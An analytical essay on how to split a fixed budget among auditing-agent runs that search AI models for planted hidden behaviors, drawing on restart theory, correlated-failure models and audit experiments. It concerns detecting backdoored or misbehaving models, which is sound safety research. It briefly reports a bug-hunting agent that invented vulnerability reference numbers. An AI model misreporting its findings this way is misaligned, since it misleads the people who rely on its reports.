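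A reliable early check would help even more. If the auditor could tell after the 5 start-up turns whether a run was on a productive path, it could stop the bad runs and continue the first good one. In the original example, this would raise the chance of detection from 81% to 99.9% with the same 120 turns. Nobody has shown that such a check exists for auditing agents, and a perfect one is unlikely, since recognizing a productive path requires some idea of what the behavior is.

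**Behaviors that appear late.** The AuditBench model that grows more peppy as a conversation goes on may look ordinary in a short run. If a behavior appears only after turn 20, no number of 15-turn runs will find it. Suppose the agent in the example can't begin to find the behavior until turn 20 instead of turn 5, with everything else unchanged. The best depth is then about 37 turns. Three runs of 40 turns find the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 30% for one run of 120 and zero for eight runs of 15.

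An auditor who doesn't know whether the behavior appears early or late should err toward longer runs, because runs too short for the behavior to appear waste the whole budget, while runs twice as long as necessary waste only part of it. Four runs of 30 turns find the early version 72% of the time and the late version 57% of the time. Those rates are nine percentage points below the best plan for the early version and about two below the best plan for the late one.

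### Restarting a search of unknown length

Computer scientists studied a similar problem in Las Vegas algorithms, which make random choices and always give a correct answer when they finish, but take a random amount of time. The user can let a run continue or restart it with new random choices. In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) worked out when to restart.

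If the distribution of finishing times is known, the best plan is to use the same cutoff d every time. Let T be the time an uninterrupted run would take. An attempt lasts min(T, d) turns, because it stops at success or at the cutoff, and it succeeds with probability p(d). On average it takes 1/p(d) attempts to succeed, so the expected total is

E[min(T, d)] / p(d)

and the best cutoff makes this as small as possible. This is a slightly different aim from maximizing the chance of detection within a fixed budget, because an early success saves time here. In the example with a 30% chance of a productive start, both aims lead to a cutoff of about 15 turns, with an expected total of 73 turns. Without restarts, the expected total is infinite, since 70% of runs never succeed.

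Restarts can help a great deal even if every run would eventually succeed. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied programs that solve logic puzzles by guessing and backtracking. On the same puzzle, some runs finished quickly and others took vastly longer, because a bad early guess can commit the program to searching a huge region that contains no solution. The finishing times were heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long runs were much more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. Restarting after a cutoff removed the heavy tail.

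Suppose the chance that a run has found nothing after t turns is 1/√(1 + t/5). A run then fails half the time with 15 turns and a fifth of the time with 120. If the 120 turns are split into eight independent runs of 15, all eight fail only once in 256 times, so the chance of success rises from 80% to 99.6%. A run that follows this formula resembles an auditing agent that commits early to a wrong idea, except that the run would always recover eventually.

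An auditor facing an unknown behavior doesn't know p(d), and a cutoff that suits one behavior may be useless for another. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also found a schedule for this situation. In multiples of some basic length, its runs last

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

After every two runs of one length, the schedule adds a run of twice that length. It therefore spends about the same total time on each length reached so far, and it keeps reaching longer ones. If restarting at the best fixed cutoff takes expected time L, this schedule takes expected time at most proportional to L log L. No schedule chosen without knowledge of the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

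The guarantee still allows some waste, which matters when the budget is small. With a basic length of 10 turns, 120 turns cover four runs of 10, two of 20 and one of 40. In the example with a 30% chance of a productive start, this mixture finds the behavior 75% of the time, six percentage points below the best plan. But with a basic length of one turn, 80 of the 120 turns go to runs that end before the 5-turn start-up is over, and the mixture finds the behavior only 37% of the time. An auditor should make the shortest runs long enough to have a realistic chance of finding something.

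The schedule also starts with few runs long enough to find late behaviors. If the behavior appears only after turn 20, just one of the seven runs in the mixture is long enough to find it, and the chance of finding it falls to 26%. Four runs of 30 turns had a 57% chance of finding that behavior and did almost as well as the mixture on the early one. The schedule is therefore most useful to an auditor who has no idea what depth is right and whose budget is large enough to reach the longer runs several times. An auditor who can narrow the depth to a factor of two or three should choose a depth in the upper part of that range.

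Audits also differ from Las Vegas algorithms, which stop only when they have a correct answer. An auditing agent may stop with a confident false report, which someone then has to spend resources checking.

### Do auditing agents get stuck?

The best-known evidence for repeated runs comes from Anthropic, which reported in July 2025 that its investigator agent's success rate in the auditing game of Marks and colleagues rose from 13% for single runs to 42% for pooled runs. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which show something of the model's internal activity. Because the agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another layer of the system combine their findings.

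If four runs each had a 13% chance of success, failed independently, and someone always recognized a correct report, together they would succeed 43% of the time, which is about the same as the pooled result of 42%. Anthropic describes the number of runs only as "many" in its announcement. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's work, Boyer (2025) mentions a "super-agent" that began with ten randomly chosen reports and did better than a single run. Boyer doesn't say whether this produced the 42% figure. If it did, the result was well short of the 75% that ten independent runs with perfect selection would achieve. The gap could be explained by runs failing on the same cases or by the super-agent ignoring or misreading correct reports.

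The experiment supports the idea that a wrong start can ruin a run, but it doesn't compare short runs with long ones. Pooling ten runs uses about ten times the budget of one run, plus whatever it takes to combine them. Anthropic would have had to let one agent work ten times as long to find out whether a longer run could have achieved the same improvement. Anthropic also warns that the success rates may not be representative of other audits, because it used this game to develop the agent.

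Some evidence suggests that an agent would have struggled in a much longer run. Anthropic reports that its agents had trouble keeping track of their progress over a long investigation, and Boyer also lists weak memory management and failure to read past the first page of a tool's results. Such problems would make later turns less productive even if the agent had chosen a good hypothesis. However, these agents date from mid-2025, and current models may not have the same problems to the same degree.

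Parallel runs finish sooner than one long run, an advantage the depth rule doesn't account for. According to Boyer, one run of the investigator took three to eight hours, depending on the tools it used. Ten runs side by side would still finish within eight hours, but a single run with the same total working time would take 30 to 80 hours. A developer with a release date might prefer the parallel runs even if the long run were somewhat more likely to find the behavior.

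### A turn limit is not a depth

Allowing an auditing agent many turns does not guarantee a long run. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained copies of a small language model to give biased answers to medical questions. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence, some recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's answers and then had up to 15 turns to question it and describe the bias. The agent was run three times on each of 163 target models.

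The instructions encouraged the agent to use most or all of its 15 turns, but in runs without interpretability tools it used only 3.4 on average, and the longest run used 14. Raising the limit to 30 would presumably have changed very little. An auditor who budgeted 15 turns per run could have done about four times as many runs with the same budget.

The agent worked longer on the harder problems. It spent an average of 4.1 turns on the age bias, which it identified least successfully, and 3.1 on the race bias, which it identified most successfully. Wang and colleagues observe that the extra effort didn't lead to better scores. But a difficult bias would produce both longer runs and lower scores, so this doesn't prove that the extra turns were useless. To measure the value of depth, they would have had to stop some runs early and make others continue on the same bias.

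An auditor who wants longer runs may do better to set a minimum length, such as the AuditBench agent's 25,000 tokens, than to raise the maximum. Whether a minimum is worthwhile depends on p(d) beyond the point where the agent would have stopped. An agent that stops after three turns may have made a sensible decision or accepted the first idea that fit the ten answers it saw.

An agent can follow a false lead, as it did with one of the models with an age bias. Without interpretability tools, every run on this model scored at least 3 out of 5. The researchers then added honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. In one of the ten starting examples, the steered answer included an invented prescription for lithium. The agent guessed that the model had learned to connect bipolar disorder with lithium, and in one run it used its whole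 budget on that idea. All the runs with this tool scored 1 out of 5, and the agent didn't test the effect of the patient's age in any of them.

A longer run in the same direction would have wasted money, but a fresh run from the same ten examples did no better. This is close to the last column of the worked example, where one chance event decides the outcome of every run. The auditor needed to change the starting examples or remove the tool.

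### What more time bought in a search for software flaws

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested longer runs more directly in *Discovery or Memorization?*, although their agents looked for security flaws in software instead of hidden behaviors in AI models. The flaws let users break an application's own rules, for example by letting an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator. In the main experiment, six agent systems succeeded in 14.6% of their attempts, each of which was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

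The researchers then chose ten flaws that none of the six systems had found, added two newer systems, and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. They scheduled 160 attempts, but the model providers' safeguards blocked 21, including every attempt by one of the new systems. Eight attempts succeeded, and only three of those needed the higher limits. Seven of the ten flaws remained undetected.

Some of the five quick successes may reflect a better model, since the other new system produced four of the eight successes. Even if all four were quick, at least one quick success came from rerunning a system, without extra depth, on a flaw it had failed on before. The ten flaws were also unusually difficult, because the researchers had picked ones that every system had failed on. Longer runs might have helped more on flaws of moderate difficulty.

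Individual runs suggest why extra time helped so little. One agent used the full 60 minutes and $27.62 testing ideas about password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication, none of which led to the flaw. Another made 138 tool calls while cycling through guesses about old vulnerabilities and inventing reference numbers for some of them. In the main experiment, the researchers attributed 35% of failures to not working out which rule the application was supposed to enforce, 24% to poor control of the process, including repetitive loops and lost information, and 22% to going in the wrong direction.

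The experiment still doesn't show that the auditor should have bought short runs instead. Fifty dollars would pay for ten attempts with a $5 limit each, but the researchers did not compare ten such attempts with one $50 attempt. If an agent can't infer the relevant rule, all ten might fail for the same reason.

### Many cheap runs against one expensive run

*Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing plans by total cost. Its agents explored virtual worlds to find planted glitches, such as a wall players can walk through or a lantern that changes color when nobody is looking. Each agent could take at most 40 actions. One copy of a small model succeeded in 15.7% of tasks, and six copies that pooled their reports succeeded in 38.0%.

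Gemini 4 Argon, a much larger model from Google, found the glitch in 54.9% of tasks when it explored a world by itself, at a cost of $3.22 per task. When six small agents explored and Gemini only reviewed their recordings, the success rate was 55.9% and the cost was $0.69 per task. This took roughly half as long because the six agents worked in parallel.

Several cheap runs and a good reviewer can match one expensive run for about a fifth of the money. Having Gemini review the recording of its own expensive run didn't help, and gave a success rate of 53.5%. But all the agents had the same limit of 40 actions, so this experiment doesn't show whether a limit of 20 or 80 would have been better. The result also required a small model that researchers had trained for the task. Without that training, six small agents and the same reviewer succeeded only 36.2% of the time.

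### More questions or more answers to each?

An auditor may also have to choose between asking many different questions once and asking a few questions many times. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a company is really serving the AI model it advertises. The method gives the model a task and several tools that could do it equally well, such as three email services, and records which one the model chooses. Different models have different preferences, so the method compares the choices with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model.

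The researchers varied the number of task templates and the number of samples from each. The table shows the share of 630 pairs of different models that the method told apart, and each row compares two plans with the same number of queries.

| Queries | More templates | More samples per template |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 templates × 5 samples: 60.5% | 5 × 10: 66.7% |
| 100 | 20 × 5: 65.6% | 10 × 10: 91.9% |
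| 200 | 40 × 5: 64.8% | 20 × 10: 94.1% |
| 250 | 10 × 25: 98.9% | 5 × 50: 97.5% |
| 300 | 60 × 5: 68.6% | 30 × 10: 95.2% |
| 500 | 20 × 25: 99.8% | 10 × 50: 99.8% |

Five samples per template are too few. Sixty templates with five samples each did worse than ten templates with ten samples each, despite using three times as many queries. Once each template has 25 samples, the advantage of repetition disappears, and at 250 queries the plan with more templates does slightly better. As in the worked example, extra breadth achieves little below a minimum depth, and above that depth there is a range where the exact split hardly matters.

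An auditor shouldn't copy these numbers, though. AgentProv compares frequencies, which requires repeated answers to the same question, whereas a search may need only one clear transcript. This helps explain why Anthropic chose differently for the agent that holds many probing conversations in parallel. According to Boyer, the company gave it 255 seed instructions and made only two attempts at each.

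### Measuring the best depth

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied both the number and length of runs within a fixed total budget when searching for planted behaviors. Evidence that agents fixate on wrong ideas makes restarts a reasonable default, but it doesn't show how many turns each run should have. The best number could also change with each new model, since an agent that is better at abandoning bad hypotheses needs to restart less.

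An auditor can estimate the whole p(d) curve from one set of long runs. The agent works for perhaps 60 turns on each of several models with planted behaviors, including some that appear late in a conversation. Every few turns, the agent writes down its best current guess, and a judge who knows the answer records when the guess first becomes correct. The share of runs with a correct guess by turn d is an estimate of p(d). The auditor should then test the chosen depth with some runs of that length, because an agent that knows it has 60 turns may begin more slowly than one that has 15.

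The estimate doesn't need to be very precise. In the worked example, 40 runs would measure p(15) with a standard error of about six percentage points. That is too imprecise to choose between runs of 12 and 20 turns, but the choice hardly matters, because they find the behavior 80.5% and 79.7% of the time with the same budget. The estimate should still be good enough to rule out runs of 6 turns, where p is only 3%.

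## How should failures that many runs share be modeled?

In the example with 120 turns, eight short runs found the behavior 81% of the time when each run had its own chance of a productive start, but only 30% of the time when all eight shared one chance. Single runs succeeded equally often in both cases, so an auditor who wants to predict the result of several runs needs a model of how they fail together as well as the success rate of a single run.

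### Independent runs that still fail together

Suppose an auditor starts the same agent many times on the same target model. Each run is randomized separately, so for a given behavior and auditor configuration, the runs are independent and each finds the behavior with the same probability p.

But the auditor doesn't know p. The behavior may be one that nearly every run finds or one that this agent almost always overlooks. Each failed run is evidence that the behavior is hard to find, so it lowers the auditor's estimate of the next run's chance of success. The runs are therefore correlated from the auditor's point of view, although none influences another.

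Statisticians describe this situation with a mixture. Draw p from a distribution that reflects how detection probabilities vary among the behaviors the auditor might face, then make n independent runs with that p. All n runs miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Averaging over the distribution gives the detection curve

D(n) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^n]

where E stands for the average over p.

The same distribution determines the pairwise correlation, c. Let m be the average of p and Var(p) its variance, the average squared distance from m. Two runs both succeed with probability E[p²], which equals m² + Var(p), whereas two unrelated runs would both succeed with probability m². Dividing the difference by the variance of a single run's outcome gives

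c = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

This is 0 if p never varies, and 1 if p is always either 0 or 1, so that all runs succeed or all fail. If m and c are both 0.1, a run succeeds 10% of the time overall, but 19% of the time when another run on the same behavior has succeeded.

A mixture of this kind can represent any pattern of dependence among attempts if their order doesn't matter and the user could keep adding attempts indefinitely. This follows from a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies to repeated answers from a language model.

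Bay and Yearick also checked where the dependence comes from, using a public record of a small language model that attempted each of 500 math problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.40 across the whole set, but differences between sessions on a fixed problem contributed a correlation of only 0.0007. Nearly all of the shared failure came from some problems being harder than others. Auditing runs are far longer than these attempts, but separately started runs have no more contact with one another than the attempts had.

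### Why the average is too optimistic

The simple formula is too optimistic when p varies because, for two or more runs, (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p: it falls steeply near zero and then flattens out. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − m)^n, and therefore D(n) ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^n

In the earlier case, half of all behaviors had p = 0.2 and the rest were unreachable, so the average p was 0.1. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the chance that ten runs all miss by 24 percentage points, but lowering it to zero adds 65 points. The gain on the easy behaviors is therefore smaller than the loss on the hard ones. With only two runs, the net loss in the chance of detection, compared with every behavior having the average p, is exactly Var(p).

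### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers encountered the same mathematics in the 1980s with N-version programming, a method meant to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. In their calculations, the engineers assumed that versions written independently would fail independently. Each version corresponds to an audit run, and an input that the version gets wrong corresponds to a behavior that the run misses.

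Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the faults that many programs shared.

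They then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two inputs eight did. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs with two or more failures would have been 127, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

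The students had not copied from one another. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one possible arrangement when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

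Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result concerns one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience. Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single programs.

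### Difficulty as the common cause

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why such programs should be expected to fail together. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the software, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random work independently, so both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². For an input chosen at random, the probability is

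E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never met and had different training.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins under it, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

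The difference can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which a program fails 0.58% of the time, always on one of four difficult inputs that seldom occur. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 0.003% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, 110 times as high, so most of the expected benefit of the second program is lost.

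An auditor can use this explanation by replacing θ(x) with 1 − p, the chance that a run misses a given behavior, which gives the mixture with n = 2. In safety-critical software, each version almost always works, and engineers worry about the rare input that makes several fail at once. Most auditing runs on a hard behavior fail, however, so the auditor needs to know how quickly the chance that every run misses it falls as runs are added. That rate depends on the whole distribution of p, especially near zero.

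### Two distributions for p

The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and the pairwise correlation it produces is 1/(a + b + 1). An auditor who has estimated m and c can therefore set

a = m(1/c − 1) and b = (1 − m)(1/c − 1)

After n failed runs, the chance that the next run succeeds is a/(a + b + n). Multiplying the chances of failure together gives the detection curve

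D(n) = 1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)]

Bay and Yearick show that the chance of a miss eventually falls in proportion to n^(−a), much more slowly than when p is fixed. At a fixed p of 0.1, about seven more runs halve the chance of a miss, however many have already failed. Under the Beta distribution, the auditor has to multiply the number of runs by 2^(1/a) for each halving, which is a factor of about 2.2 when a = 0.9 and about 10 when a = 0.3. The factor is larger when a is small because many behaviors then have a p close to zero.

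The Beta model still assumes that persistence will eventually pay, since no behavior has a p of exactly zero. That assumption is wrong for an agent that can only chat if the behavior appears only when the target model handles files. A model with an unreachable share covers such cases. Let u be the share of behaviors that the auditor configuration can never find, and let every other behavior have the same detection probability r. Then

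D(n) = (1 − u)(1 − (1 − r)^n)

which can never exceed 1 − u. The average is m = (1 − u)r, and the correlation is c = (r − m)/(1 − m).

Both models are simplifications, since reachable behaviors don't all have the same r and few real agents have a nonzero chance of finding every behavior. An auditor can combine the models by letting r follow a Beta distribution across the reachable behaviors, which multiplies the Beta curve by 1 − u. The combined model has three numbers to estimate instead of two, and a benchmark with a few dozen planted behaviors may not provide enough information to estimate all three.

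### What the design effect measures

Survey researchers have a standard correction for correlated data. If they interview several people in each household, the answers within a household resemble one another, so ten interviews in one home are worth less than ten in different homes. The correction applies to auditing runs in the same way. Each run's outcome has variance m(1 − m), and each pair of runs on the same behavior adds a covariance of c × m(1 − m). The variance of the share of n runs that succeed is therefore

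m(1 − m)/n × [1 + (n − 1)c]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Because of it, n correlated runs estimate m only as precisely as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent runs would. With c = 0.1, 100 runs on one behavior are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than 1/c = 10.

For measuring an auditing agent's average detection probability, the budget is better spent on other planted behaviors after a few runs on one. Bay and Yearick found that for estimating a model's average score on math problems, 10,000 attempts at each problem carried about as much information as two independent ones.

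It is tempting to go further and put n_eff into the detection formula, as if 100 correlated runs had the same chance of finding a behavior as nine independent ones. With m = c = 0.1, this would mean that no budget could raise detection above 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on the use of AI in security reviews, proves that this conclusion doesn't follow. Its counterexample consists of two distributions of p:

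- In one, p has the Beta distribution with a = 0.9 and b = 8.1.
- In the other, p is 0.19 for 10/19 of behaviors and zero for the remaining 9/19.

Both distributions have an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.009, which makes the pairwise correlation 0.009/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.1. Under either distribution, one run finds the behavior 10% of the time and at least one of two runs finds it 18.1% of the time, so no experiment that runs the agent twice on each behavior could distinguish them.

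The two curves separate as the number of runs grows. After ten runs, the chance of detection is 52% under the Beta distribution and 46% under the two-point distribution. After a hundred, it is 90% and 53%. With unlimited runs, it approaches 100% under the Beta distribution and 10/19, or about 53%, under the two-point distribution, so the 65% limit from the design effect is wrong for both.

The correlation fails to predict detection because it describes only pairs of runs. That is enough for the variance of an average, but the chance that all n runs miss depends on how all n behave together. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts in 1985 about using a single correlation coefficient to describe how programs fail together.

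The curves differ in how quickly the chance of success falls as failures accumulate. Under the Beta distribution, the eleventh run has a 4.7% chance of succeeding if the first ten have failed, and the hundred-and-first has a 0.8% chance if the first hundred have failed. These chances shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, which makes eventual success certain. Under the two-point distribution, the eleventh run has a 2.3% chance, and the hundred-and-first has a chance below one in a billion, because a behavior with p = 0.19 would almost certainly have turned up by then.

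Knowing m and c still narrows the range of possible detection probabilities. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that, for any mixture, the chance of detection approaches a limit between m/(m + c(1 − m)) and 1 as the number of runs grows, and that the two distributions in the counterexample reach the ends of this range. For ten runs with m = c = 0.1, a related bound and Jensen's inequality put the chance of detection between 37% and 65%. That range may be narrow enough to reject a plan, but it can't support a promise about a much larger budget.

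### Can data settle which model is right?

For small numbers of runs, an auditing team doesn't need any of these models. If it has run its agent 16 times on each of many planted behaviors, it can choose four of the 16 runs at random for each behavior and count how often at least one of the four succeeded. This estimates D(4) directly, and the same method works for any number of runs up to 16. The team needs a model only to predict results beyond 16 runs, where the Beta and unreachable-share models disagree most.

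More runs help, but no finite number can prove that a behavior is unreachable. Suppose half of all behaviors have p = 0 in one world and p = 0.0001 in another, with everything else the same. A hundred runs on a randomly chosen behavior would give the same results in both worlds at least 99.5% of the time. Yet the limit of detection is 50 percentage points higher in the second world, because an auditor with an unlimited budget would find those behaviors too.

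With a budget of a few hundred runs, this distinction has no practical importance because the auditor will almost certainly miss these behaviors either way. It matters when someone extrapolates a fitted curve to a budget a thousand times larger. The choice of formula then mostly determines the curve's final level, so the auditor needs another reason to believe that level, such as knowing that the agent cannot use a tool that triggers the behavior.

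### Separating the causes

One auditor configuration may find a behavior that another can't. A run may miss a behavior for three reasons. The agent may commit early to a wrong idea, which affects only that run. The configuration may be unable to identify the behavior, as when the agents that investigated the increasingly peppy AuditBench model mistook its habit for sycophancy. Or the behavior may have a trigger so specific that no available configuration would find it.

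A layered model gives each level its own probability. Let t be the chance that the behavior is within reach of at least some configurations of the kind the auditor has. If it is, let s be the chance that any particular configuration can find it, independently of the others. If that configuration can, each of its runs succeeds with probability r. An auditor who uses k configurations for j runs each then has

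D = t [1 − (1 − s(1 − (1 − r)^j))^k]

If a configuration can find the behavior, the chance that at least one of its j runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)^j. Multiplying this by s gives the chance that one configuration succeeds. Subtracting that product from 1 and raising the result to the power k gives the chance that all k configurations fail.

Suppose t = 0.8, s = 0.625 and r = 0.2. Each run then succeeds 10% of the time on average, and twenty independent runs would find the behavior 88% of the time. The table shows what twenty runs achieve under the layered model.

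| Plan | Found in 20 runs | Limit with unlimited runs of the same configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 configuration, 20 runs | 49% | 50% |
| 2 configurations, 10 runs each | 64% | 69% |
| 4 configurations, 5 runs each | 71% | 78% |
| 20 configurations, 1 run each | 74% | 80% |

With one configuration, detection has almost reached its limit after twenty runs, so more runs would add very little. Dividing the same twenty runs between two configurations raises detection by 15 percentage points. Going from four configurations to twenty adds only three or four points, which would rarely justify the work of building and testing sixteen more.

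An auditor can also use the model to decide when to switch configurations. After one failed run, another run of the same configuration has an 8.9% chance of success, and a run of a new configuration has a 9.7% chance. After ten failures, the chances are 1.9% and 8.0%. So if equally good configurations are available without using more of the budget, the auditor should switch after every failure. If preparing them uses much of the budget, running each one a few times makes more sense.

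The correlations also differ by level. In this example, two runs of different configurations have a correlation of 0.028, which comes entirely from the target model's behavior. Two runs of the same configuration have a correlation of 0.111. Bay and Yearick combine two levels as c_b + (1 − c_b)c_w, where c_b comes from differences between problems and c_w is the correlation that remains on a fixed problem. Here c_b is 0.028 and c_w is 0.086, which gives 0.111.

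The main weakness of the layered model is its assumption that configurations are blind independently. Two sets of instructions for the same underlying model will probably share many blind spots. An auditor can add a layer that groups configurations into families and allows a whole family to be blind. But each layer adds a probability that the auditor has to estimate from experiments with planted behaviors.

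### How reliability engineers treat common causes

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants also have to model shared failures, in their case among backup pumps and valves. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has its analysts identify common-cause component groups, which are components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they share a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment. Auditing runs with the same underlying model, instructions and tools form such a group. Grouping runs this way focuses the auditor on what they share, which the auditor can list before the first run.

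The simplest model of these groups is the beta-factor model, which is unrelated to the Beta distribution. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, explains that in this model components either fail individually or all fail together from a common cause. The beta factor is the share of each component's failures that comes from the common cause.

In an audit, the beta-factor model is the same as the unreachable-share model. If half of all behaviors are unreachable and each run has a 0.2 probability of finding any of the rest, then 90% of runs fail. Unreachability, the common cause, accounts for 50 of those 90 percentage points, so the beta factor is 56%.

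A binomial failure rate model is less absolute. It treats the common cause as a shock that each component may or may not survive, and it can include separate lethal shocks that none survive. For a batch of auditing runs, let g be the chance of a shock and h the chance that the shock ruins a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Then

D(n) = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − p)^n − g(1 − p(1 − h))^n

Suppose each run has probability p = 0.2 of finding the behavior and the auditor makes ten runs. Without shocks, at least one run finds the behavior 89% of the time. If 30% of batches suffer a shock that ruins half of the successful runs, detection falls to 82%. If the shock is lethal, meaning it ruins all of them, detection falls to 62%. The invented lithium prescription in the starting examples for one of the medical models was close to a lethal shock. Using fresh starting examples for each run would make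 such problems affect runs separately rather than the whole batch.

Reliability engineers also find these probabilities hard to estimate. Kelly and Hemphill compared several estimators on simulated data that imitated the sparse records from real plants. Binomial failure rate estimators did best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, but they could underestimate the true probability when the failures didn't follow the model. The beta-factor method was conservative. Common causes in audits are not extremely rare, so this ranking may not apply to them. But a detailed, wrong model can still underestimate their probability, so an auditor with little data has reason to prefer a simple model that errs toward pessimism.

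### Can different methods do better than independence?

In a mixture model, failures of identical runs are never negatively correlated, so repeating a run can at best give independent failures. Runs that differ by design can have negatively correlated failures. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the work of Eckhardt and Lee to programs written by different methods, such as different languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty.

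In an audit, let q_A be the chance that a run of configuration A misses a given behavior, and q_B the same for configuration B. For a behavior chosen at random, one run of each will both miss with probability

E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A] E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance is positive if the two configurations find the same behaviors hard and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, in which case the pair does better than two independent runs.

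For example, suppose that half of all behaviors depend on the topic and half on the kind of user. Each run of configuration A finds a given topic behavior with probability 0.2 and never finds the others, while B does the reverse. Twenty runs of either configuration find a randomly chosen behavior 49% of the time. Ten runs of each find it 89% of the time, slightly more than the 88% expected from twenty independent runs with p = 0.1.

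Mixing configurations can help even without a negative covariance. Since (q_A − q_B)² can't be negative, q_A q_B is never more than the average of q_A² and q_B². The miss rate for one run of each configuration is therefore no higher than the average of the miss rates for two runs of A and two runs of B. If those two rates are equal, the mixed pair does at least as well as either matched pair.

Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to spread a fixed number of versions over several methods when only one version needs to work. An auditor likewise needs only one run to succeed. With five versions and three equally good methods, AABBC is better than AAABC, where each letter is the method used for one version. The result doesn't hold for systems that decide by majority vote, and Littlewood and colleagues note that using different methods can make a group of three versions perform worse in such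 systems.

The condition that the configurations be equally good matters, because configuration B may be very different from A and still find so little that a second run of A would be a better use of the budget. The best pair may not even include the best single configuration, since two mediocre configurations that miss different behaviors can find more together than two good ones that miss the same behaviors. Littlewood and colleagues caution that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, although it is possible in theory. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, but the comparison was contrived. In the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation was positive.

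Recent experiments with AI programmers suggest that changing the model removes only part of the shared failure. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

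The remaining 21 programs often had the same fault. Programs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs, and programs from different agents did so in 87 of 158 pairs. Many made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. In the layered model, a fault shared by so many agents comes mostly from the problem, so another configuration of the same general kind gives little protection against it.

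Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style, so an auditor who wants runs to fail independently should probably vary the model before rewriting the instructions.

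## How often do real auditing runs fail together, and does varying the auditor help?

Writing a program to a specification differs from finding a hidden behavior, so an auditor also needs evidence from audits. The most detailed evidence comes from AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues that runs one auditing agent with many different tools on the same target models.

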